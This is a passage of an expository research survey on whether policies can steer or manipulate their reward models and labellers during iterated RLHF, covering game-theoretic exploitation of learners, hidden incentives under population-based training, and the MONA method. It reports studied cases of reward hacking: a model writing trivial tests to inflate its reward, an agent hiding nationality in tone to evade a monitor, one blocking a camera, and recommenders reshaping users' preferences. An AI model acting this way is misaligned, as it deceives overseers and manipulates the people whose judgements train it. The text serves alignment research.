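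The counterfactual method can make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. The designer chooses a default policy $\pi$ in advance, and the agent must use the reward function that the process would have learned under that policy:

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho)$$

In the grid world, the default was to walk straight to the mother. For a reward model, the closest equivalent is to collect comparisons only from a fixed policy, such as the language model before RLHF. The policy in training would then have no effect on the data. But the reward model would go out of date, which is the problem iterated RLHF is meant to solve.

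Mixing the two kinds of data partly protects against rigging. If half the data for the one-weight reward model always came from an even mix of short and long answers, the policy could move $w$ only between 0.31 and 0.57, instead of between 0.25 and 1. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process people can modify while it runs will be riggable, but they leave open whether some compromise could be almost unriggable and still let people correct it along the way.

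In all these cases, an output's label doesn't depend on what the labeller has seen before. Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption and let a person's reward function change over time. They measure an AI system's influence by comparing the person's preferences with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it changes how those preferences develop.

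Retraining may not undo such a change. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a recommender system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He then approves of more conspiracy videos, so a reward model trained on his new ratings rewards them too. Starting from random weights wouldn't help, because Bob's own preferences have changed. Labellers who read thousands of a policy's outputs might similarly come to prefer its style. This can't happen if the labeller is a frozen language model, as in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. Using new people in every round would also keep the effect from carrying over between rounds, unless the policy's outputs had already influenced them outside training.

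A policy can't practise influence that takes more steps than its training horizon covers, so a short horizon removes some kinds of influence, though not those that work immediately. Carroll and colleagues also compared eight objectives for systems that can change people's preferences. Each either rewarded influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be practical. One requires the system to do at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to hold. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this requirement. The examples are small constructed models, so they show that incentives to influence people can exist, but not how easily a policy could change real labellers.

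### Exploiting a learner that has no regret

Game theory gives exact limits on how much a shaper can earn from some kinds of learner. In the basic setting, two players repeat a game with finitely many actions for $T$ rounds, and the opponent follows a known learning algorithm. If $a_t$ is the shaper's action, $b_t$ the opponent's and $u$ the opponent's payoff, the opponent's regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg} = \max_b \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, b) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, b_t).$$

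An algorithm's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round against the same moves by the shaper. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round tends to zero whatever the shaper does.

The shaper's benchmark is the Stackelberg value $V$, the most it can earn per round by committing to one strategy, possibly a randomized one, when the opponent plays its best response. The Good Shepherd method looks for such a commitment.

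Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a shaper can get arbitrarily close to $V$ against any no-regret learner if none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated (never better than some mix of the others). The shaper can't earn more than $V$ in the long run if the players' payoffs always add up to the same number or the learner has only two actions.

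With three actions, the shaper can earn much more from a mean-based learner, one that rarely chooses an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. Many standard algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which makes each action's probability proportional to an exponential function of its total past payoff. The game below is Deng and colleagues' example with one small payoff set to 0.1. The shaper chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

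| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The shaper earns most when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, but if the shaper commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle. With an even mix, Right is a best response and the shaper averages 0. No other commitment earns more, so $V = 0$.

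Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always chooses the action that would have earned the most so far, which approximates a mean-based algorithm. The shaper plays Top for the first half and Bottom for the second. The last column shows what each of the learner's actions would have earned up to that point.

| Rounds | Shaper | Learner | Shaper's earnings | Totals for Left, Middle, Right |
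|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | −450, 0, 0 |

The shaper averages 0.9 per round. The learner gains 50, loses 50 and then earns nothing, for a total of 0. It has no regret, because no single action played in every round would have earned it more. Middle would have earned it 1 in every round of the second half, but the learner doesn't choose Middle then because the losses from playing it in the first half would keep Middle's total too low.

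Swap regret measures this kind of mistake. It groups the rounds by the action the learner chose and compares each group with the best alternative for those rounds. In the 450 rounds when the learner played Right, Middle would have earned 450 more, so the learner's swap regret is 0.45 per round. Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* why a learner with vanishing swap regret would avoid the trap. When the learner switches to Right, it starts a fresh record of what the alternatives would have earned, and Middle's total soon exceeds Right's.

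Deng and colleagues proved that no shaper can earn more than $V$ in the long run against such a learner. If the learner's swap regret is close to zero, each action $b$ it plays is close to a best response to the shaper's average play in the rounds where it plays $b$. The shaper therefore earns little more than $V$ in those rounds. Since this holds for every action, the shaper also earns little more than $V$ over the whole game.

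The limit can take a long time to apply. In a game that Hartline describes, the shaper earns 1 when it gets the learner to choose Left over Right, and the learner loses only a small amount by doing so. If that loss is 0.01, a swap regret of 0.005 per round lets the shaper earn 0.5 per round more than $V$. In games with private information or several successive moves, the limit also requires stronger guarantees than vanishing swap regret.

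Matching pennies is zero-sum with a Stackelberg value of 0, so when M-FOS earned 0.20 per round over 100 updates, the naive learner's regret must have averaged at least 0.20 per round, which is far from no regret. The two-action limit doesn't apply to the iterated prisoner's dilemma, because there the learner chooses among policies that respond to earlier rounds.

### The difficulty of finding the best plan

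Even when a shaper can earn more than $V$, finding the best plan may take too much computation. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, studied a shaper that knows both players' payoffs and faces multiplicative weights with a known step size. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a plan whose payoff is within some fixed amount per round of the best. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The proof encodes a version of the travelling salesman problem in the game, so a near-optimal plan would give a near-optimal tour.

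*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extended the result to every deterministic mean-based learner that responds to small enough differences in past totals. Letting the shaper play randomly doesn't make the problem easier. In zero-sum games, however, the shaper can simply play its best response to the learner's current strategy in each round, and its total falls short of the best plan's by no more than the learner's regret.

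Both hardness proofs use specially constructed games whose number of actions grows with the number of rounds. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open how much random change to the payoffs would break the result. Efficient methods exist for some simpler cases, including games with two actions per player and certain auctions. A shaper can also profit without finding the best plan, as the switch from Top to Bottom shows. The hardness results rule out an efficient general method for optimal exploitation, but they don't limit how much a shaper can earn.

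*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) constructs games in which a shaper that doesn't know the learner's payoffs needs exponentially many rounds to get close to $V$ against one particular mean-based learner. To see how the learner responds to a new action, the shaper has to play that action until it outweighs all earlier play, so each test takes several times as long as the last. Against a no-swap-regret learner, a polynomial number of rounds is enough in the same games. A long memory can therefore make a learner slower to figure out, even though it can also make the learner easier to exploit.

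### How far the theory applies to a reward model

In this theory, a reward model's parameters would be its action, and its accuracy would be its payoff. Without the KL penalty, the Stackelberg value is the highest average score a policy can get from a reward model fully trained on that policy's outputs. This value is 1 for the reward model with one weight. Two policies scored higher than this: the one that alternated between short and long answers got 1.125, and the one that exploited the pool got about 1.12.

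The alternating policy exploits swap regret. Whenever $w$ is 1, the policy writes long answers. A weight of 0.25 would fit those answers, but the reward model repeats the error in every cycle. Pooling makes the reward model more like the learner in the three-action game. With pooling, the reward model chooses the weight that best fits the whole record, so the old short answers influence its choice more than the new long ones.

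Real reward models don't meet the conditions for the limit at $V$. They have a continuous range of parameters instead of a short list of actions, and training a neural network by gradient descent doesn't guarantee vanishing regret, let alone vanishing swap regret. Their payoffs also change if the labellers' preferences change, whereas payoffs are fixed in the theory.

Exploitation is also harder in ordinary RLHF because the policy doesn't observe the reward model's learning rule or payoffs, which the theory usually assumes the shaper knows. The hardness proofs don't establish how difficult exploiting a reward model would be, because the learner's payoffs in them can be chosen to make the proof work, whereas a reward model's payoff has to be the accuracy of its predictions.

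## Does ordinary training give a policy a reason to steer its reward model?

Training may never teach a policy to steer its reward model, even if steering would raise the policy's later scores. A policy learns to steer only if the outputs that influenced the reward model's retraining get some of the credit for the higher scores that follow, and in ordinary RLHF they get none.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, use a common way of assigning credit. The policy writes $K$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and each response gets its own score minus the average of the others:

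$$\hat A_j = r_j - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{i \neq j} r_i$$

All $K$ scores come from the same version of the reward model. Suppose training the reward model on one response would raise every later score by a point. That response gets no credit for the gain, because the formula doesn't include later scores. Later responses get no extra credit either, since adding a point to every score leaves the differences between them the same.

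PPO usually spreads credit over the tokens within a response, but not from one response to another. In *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the reward model's score arrives at the last token, and every earlier token has a reward of zero. Training then passes the score back to the earlier tokens without discounting it.

This is why the parameter-steering term is missing from standard iterative RLHF in Gauthier and colleagues' analysis. The policy's training gives it no reason to accept a lower score now for a more generous reward model later. A policy can still get credit for effects that come after a reward model update if developers select among whole training runs, or if a judge adapts during the interaction over which the policy's rewards are summed.

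### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how selection can make short-sighted learners act for the future. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. For instance, a news recommender can improve its accuracy by predicting its users better or by changing them to be easier to predict.

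An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's measured performance. The incentive is revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and experience, and hidden if it would not. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

In iterated RLHF, an incentive to steer the reward model can exist over several rounds but be hidden from a policy that gets credit for one response at a time. Even when training reveals an incentive, the learner may fail to pursue it because the behaviour is too hard to learn or another incentive outweighs it. A policy that doesn't steer is therefore weak evidence that its training hides the incentive. To address this, Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests" so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

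The first is a prediction problem. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers with mean zero, so the best prediction for both is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the first number's variance from the error one step later.

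In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the current reward by half a point and lowers the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The learner uses a simple policy gradient with a discount factor of zero, so its updates count only the current reward. It should therefore defect, and it passes the test if it does.

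### Why selection makes short-sighted learners act for the future

Without population-based training (PBT), the gradient learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added PBT, which runs several learners in parallel. Every $T$ steps, PBT replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20%, including their parameters, and randomly changes the learners' settings, such as the learning rate. It ranked learners only by their loss or reward in the last step of each interval.

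With PBT and a large population, learners often failed both tests, even though each learner's own updates still ignored the future and the measure of performance had not changed. Larger populations made failure more common because they were more likely to contain a learner that happened to do well by acting for the future. Shorter intervals between selection steps also made failure more common because selection happened more often.

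One reason is that population-based training (PBT) selects learners over a longer period than their own updates cover. If a selection interval lasts several steps, the reward in its last step depends on what the learner did in the step before. Learners that have been cooperating score better in that last step, and PBT copies them.

This can't explain why PBT also produced cooperation when $T = 1$. Krueger and colleagues suggest that PBT then favors cooperators because of a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago and so is probably collecting the benefit. If five learners always cooperate, each earns 0. If one switches to defection, it earns 1/2 once, and PBT copies it over another learner, which also earns 1/2 once. After that, both defectors earn −1/2, less than the three cooperators, and PBT replaces them.

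Krueger and colleagues isolated each mechanism with a different algorithm. When they replaced PBT in the outer loop with a policy gradient on the summed reward of the last $T$ steps, learners cooperated only if $T$ was greater than 1. To isolate the correlation, they used Q-learning with no outer loop and a discount factor of zero. This learner keeps an average reward for each action and takes the action with the higher average, except that here it acted at random 10% of the time. In 10 of 30 runs it kept cooperating most of the time. Whenever the average for defection rose above that for cooperation, the learner defected several times in a row and earned −1/2 for each defection after the first, which lowered the average for defection again. Cooperation lasted only from a specially chosen starting point, and the learner always came to defect from ordinary ones.

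The Q-learning result shows that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, even without selection. But PBT is more relevant to reward models. If each run in a population has its own reward model, a run that happens to steer its reward model early will score higher later. Selection on those scores would copy that run's policy, even though no gradient step rewarded it for steering.

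### Context swapping and the recommender

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which trains $N$ learners in $N$ copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. A learner that cooperates therefore leaves the benefit to the next learner, and its own rank in the population falls. If $N$ is greater than the number of steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next round.

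Context swapping brought the results of both unit tests close to those without PBT, except that with a population of ten and selection at every step, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In every run, it also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation.

The third experiment simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article the current user would click, and the environment showed that article most prominently. Seeing the article increased the user's interest in similar ones. Users whose interests it matched also became more likely to return, relative to other types. Krueger and colleagues built the environment so that the recommender would change its users with or without PBT, then tested whether selection would increase the change.

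Selecting among 20 recommenders for accuracy every ten steps made accuracy rise faster. Users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and interests changed more in total. Within a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience. These results held across 20 trials, but only if the types of user started out about equally common and the audience changed faster than individual interests did.

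At equal accuracy, PBT changed the recommender's audience more than ordinary training did when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners can act on the incentive that PBT reveals. If the same holds for reward models, tests on weak policies could miss steering that appears in stronger ones. But the threshold is hard to interpret because accuracy is partly a result of the change. The recommender's task is easier when only one type of user is left, so the runs with high accuracy may be the ones in which the audience had already changed.

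In the recommender, context swapping had no significant effect on how much users changed under PBT, and without PBT it mainly slowed learning. The copies of the environment started with the same users but diverged, so the best predictions in one were no longer the best in another. Reward models trained on different policies' outputs would also diverge, so it is doubtful that rotating policies among them would work much better.

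### Which choices in language-model training resemble this selection?

Developers of language models select among checkpoints (saved versions of a model), settings and whole models. This selection can favour steering only if each run has its own reward-model history, the choice depends on scores that steering can raise, and the chosen parameters carry over into further training. In the unit tests, PBT met all three conditions many times per run.

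Choosing a checkpoint carries its parameters forward. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, describes continuing a reinforcement-learning run past the checkpoint that was eventually selected, and averaging checkpoints between stages. But the reward in that run was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so there was no reward model to steer. Checkpoints from a single run also share one reward-model history, so selecting among them can't favour a run that steered its reward model over one that didn't, though it can favour the point in the run where scores were most inflated.

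Developers usually tune settings by comparing several training runs, which can have separate reward models. If they keep only the best settings and start again, any steering behaviour a policy learned is lost with its parameters. Selection can still favour settings that make steering more likely, such as a weak KL penalty, but each new policy has to learn to steer again.

Successive generations of models are the slowest case. A new model often inherits outputs, comparisons or weights from the last, and developers keep the approaches that did well. But developers produce few generations, and each choice gives little information. Choosing the best of 16 runs gives at most four bits about which parameters to keep. By contrast, PBT in the recommender experiment replaced four of the 20 learners every ten steps.

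Some pipelines combine the models they train, whereas PBT discards the ones that score worst. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, with reward models tailored to that domain. A single model then learns to imitate all the experts. The final model could pick up a steering habit from one of them, but the experts don't compete with each other on their scores.

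Whether selection between runs favours steering depends largely on how developers compare the runs. Scores from separately trained reward models have no common zero, so a careful developer would use human judgements, a fixed judge or a benchmark instead. Steering a reward model into overrating a style doesn't help a run on such a test unless the test overrates that style too. Using a common reward model retrained on the outputs of every run would also weaken selection for steering, much as context swapping does, because one run's steering would raise its competitors' scores too. Selection is most likely to favour steering when each run has its own reward model and developers trust that model's final scores.

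### How shaping can arise without a separate outer loop

Shaper and COALA-PG assign credit across the opponent's updates because their designers sum the return over a whole trial. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that ordinary reinforcement learning can do the same if the opponent adapts within a single episode. Like Shaper, the paper's agents were recurrent networks that adapt through memory. They did so within an episode, which is called in-context learning.

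The agents played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma per episode. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1 point and mutual defection gave 0, while a lone defector got 2 and the cooperator got −1. Each agent played another learning agent in half its episodes and a fixed strategy with five random probabilities of cooperating in the other half. The agents had to work out from the moves which kind of opponent they faced.

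Weis and colleagues trained agents with either A2C, a standard policy-gradient method with a value estimate, or predictive policy improvement. The second method trains a network to predict actions, observations and rewards, then uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favours the actions that do best. With either method, agents came to cooperate with each other. They ended in mutual defection if the fixed strategies were missing from training, or if they were told at the start of each episode whom they were playing.

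To explain this, Weis and colleagues separated the process into stages:

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its opponent and move to the best response within an episode.
2. They froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, because the frozen one still adapted to whatever it faced. With A2C, the extortioner earned about 1.25 per round, more than mutual cooperation pays.
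3. They trained two extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during an episode, and the updates to their weights then reinforced the change.

The frozen agent corresponds to the naive learner, except that all its adaptation happens within one episode. An extortioner's early moves affect how the opponent plays later in the same episode, and ordinary reinforcement learning already credits a move with the rewards that follow it in the episode. The slower changes to the extortioner's weights serve as the outer loop. In the full experiment, each agent both adapts during episodes and learns to exploit the other's adaptation.

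Without varied opponents, an agent has no need to adapt within an episode, so the other agent has no adaptation to shape. Telling the agent which opponent it faces has the same effect. The last stage was less reliable with A2C, where some pairs of extortioners moved towards cooperation and later fell back to defection. These results all come from small networks playing one two-action game.

A policy can't steer a reward model that has fixed weights and scores each response separately, because nothing the policy writes changes how the next response is scored. A language model used as a judge could be different if its prompt includes the policy's earlier outputs or the judge's own earlier verdicts, since these can change its later verdicts. If the policy's return also adds up several verdicts, ordinary training would credit an early output with its effect on later verdicts. The policy could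 then learn to write early outputs that make later verdicts more favorable, even though the judge's weights never change. Weis and colleagues didn't test judges, and unlike their agents, a judge has no payoff that the policy can grant or withhold.

### How often do reward models and judges change during training?

Reward models usually stay fixed while a policy trains against them. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* explains that this keeps the objective stationary, and Huang and colleagues say that full retraining at every iteration takes too much compute. But Gauthier and colleagues say leading pipelines have moved to retraining reward models periodically on fresh outputs. Both can be true if retraining happens between rounds of policy training, as it did in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. That experiment also restarted the policy from the original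 model in every round, which discarded the parameters that had influenced the last reward model.

Other recent systems update the judge more often, but they get its labels from different sources. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) makes two policy updates and one reward-model update per round, and its experiments ran for two rounds. The reward model trains on comparisons designed to capture how the policy has changed. *CineEvolve* (2026), a system for generating multi-shot videos, trains one model as both director and critic. After each director phase, the model produces new storyboards, and an outside teacher model labels their defects for the next critic phase. The policy can influence which storyboards the critic learns from, but not how the teacher labels them.

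Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2 acts as a critic of its own answers on tasks that have no checkable solution, such as report writing, according to Kimi's page on the model. Nain's *Kimi K2*, a summary of the technical report, adds that training refines this critic on the model's own attempts at tasks with verifiable rewards. These checks provide labels from outside the model, but they don't cover the tasks where the critic's judgement matters most, so its accuracy on those tasks depends on how well it generalises.

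Huang and colleagues' own method updates the reward model at every training step. To limit computation, it trains only the scoring layer and a small attention module that feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model. For each prompt, it uses the highest-scoring response in the group as the preferred example and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected example. The policy therefore affects the reward model through both its outputs and its activations, and no labeller checks the result. If the reward model overrates a style enough to rank it first, the next update uses that ranking as a training label.

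The method still raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark for following instructions, by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points over the same algorithm with an ordinary reward model. Frequent updates give a policy more opportunities to influence its scorer, but here they don't show that it has an incentive to do so, because each response still gets credit only relative to the others in its group.

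Some critics train alongside a policy without supplying its reward. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), the critic writes feedback that an agent uses to revise its attempt. Revising with this feedback improved rewards more than trying again, and the gap grew late in training, when the critic had adapted to the agent. In *Limite 1B*, the critic predicts the policy's return. It is updated twice for each policy update, but the reward is still the correctness of the answer.

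None of these systems rewards a response based on the scores the judge gives after a later update. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a policy learns to steer a reward model over several retrainings. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but they added the steering correction to the objective themselves, and it accounts for only one update. A model that can reason about its own training might also try to influence its next reward model without ever having been rewarded for doing so.

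### Short-sighted training as a remedy

By default, ordinary RLHF does not optimize a policy for its effects on later retraining. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes deliberately making agents short-sighted to prevent multi-step reward hacking. In this kind of hacking, an agent gets a high return from an undesired plan that needs at least two steps to work, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting its absence.

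MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, leaves later rewards out of the agent's objective and adds an overseer's forecast instead:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left[ r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \right]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s_i$, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to control its current state and rewards but not later ones. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them.

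In the first MONA experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash helped write the criteria for its own evaluation. It wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. It received a reward for valid and correct tests, but none for covering the problem well. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. Its recorded reward was higher than with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. Both methods used the same rewards, and the only difference was that MONA did not pass the reward for the code back to the test-writing step.

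The second experiment involved loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. In this artificial dataset, nationality always predicted the right answer, and cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised mentions of nationality. The ordinary agent avoided the penalty but conveyed nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality, this agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

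The third was a grid world in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect both rewards. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With longer horizons it blocked the camera, while with a horizon of one step and accurate approval it behaved as intended. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

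MONA stops working if approval depends on outcomes. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the decision-maker judge each rewritten application, then used the score of that decision as the approval. The agent again learned to encode nationality in its tone, because doing so now raised its immediate approval. A reward model that supplies approval could cause the same problem if developers retrained it on the final results of earlier episodes. It would learn to approve the first step of any plan that had ended in a high reward, even if a person would not have endorsed that step.

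The method also has drawbacks. A MONA agent earns less recorded reward almost by definition, and it can't learn good plans that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues' example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and that later proved brilliant. MONA also doesn't prevent one-step hacks, such as writing code that just returns the expected answers to the tests, or misleading the overseer about the current action. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought it better to try monitoring first.

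In the prisoner's dilemma test of the PBT experiments, every learner optimised a single step, but selection still made them cooperate with their future selves. So short-sighted updates would not protect a reward model from steering if developers chose among runs using scores from reward models that those runs had influenced.

A short-sighted policy can still exploit its current reward model, which Gauthier and colleagues' correction is meant to prevent. A policy can optimise the relaxed and lookahead versions of this correction one response at a time, as MONA requires, even though the correction adds foresight and MONA removes it. The exact version is harder to reconcile with MONA because it rewards a response for its effect on scores after retraining.
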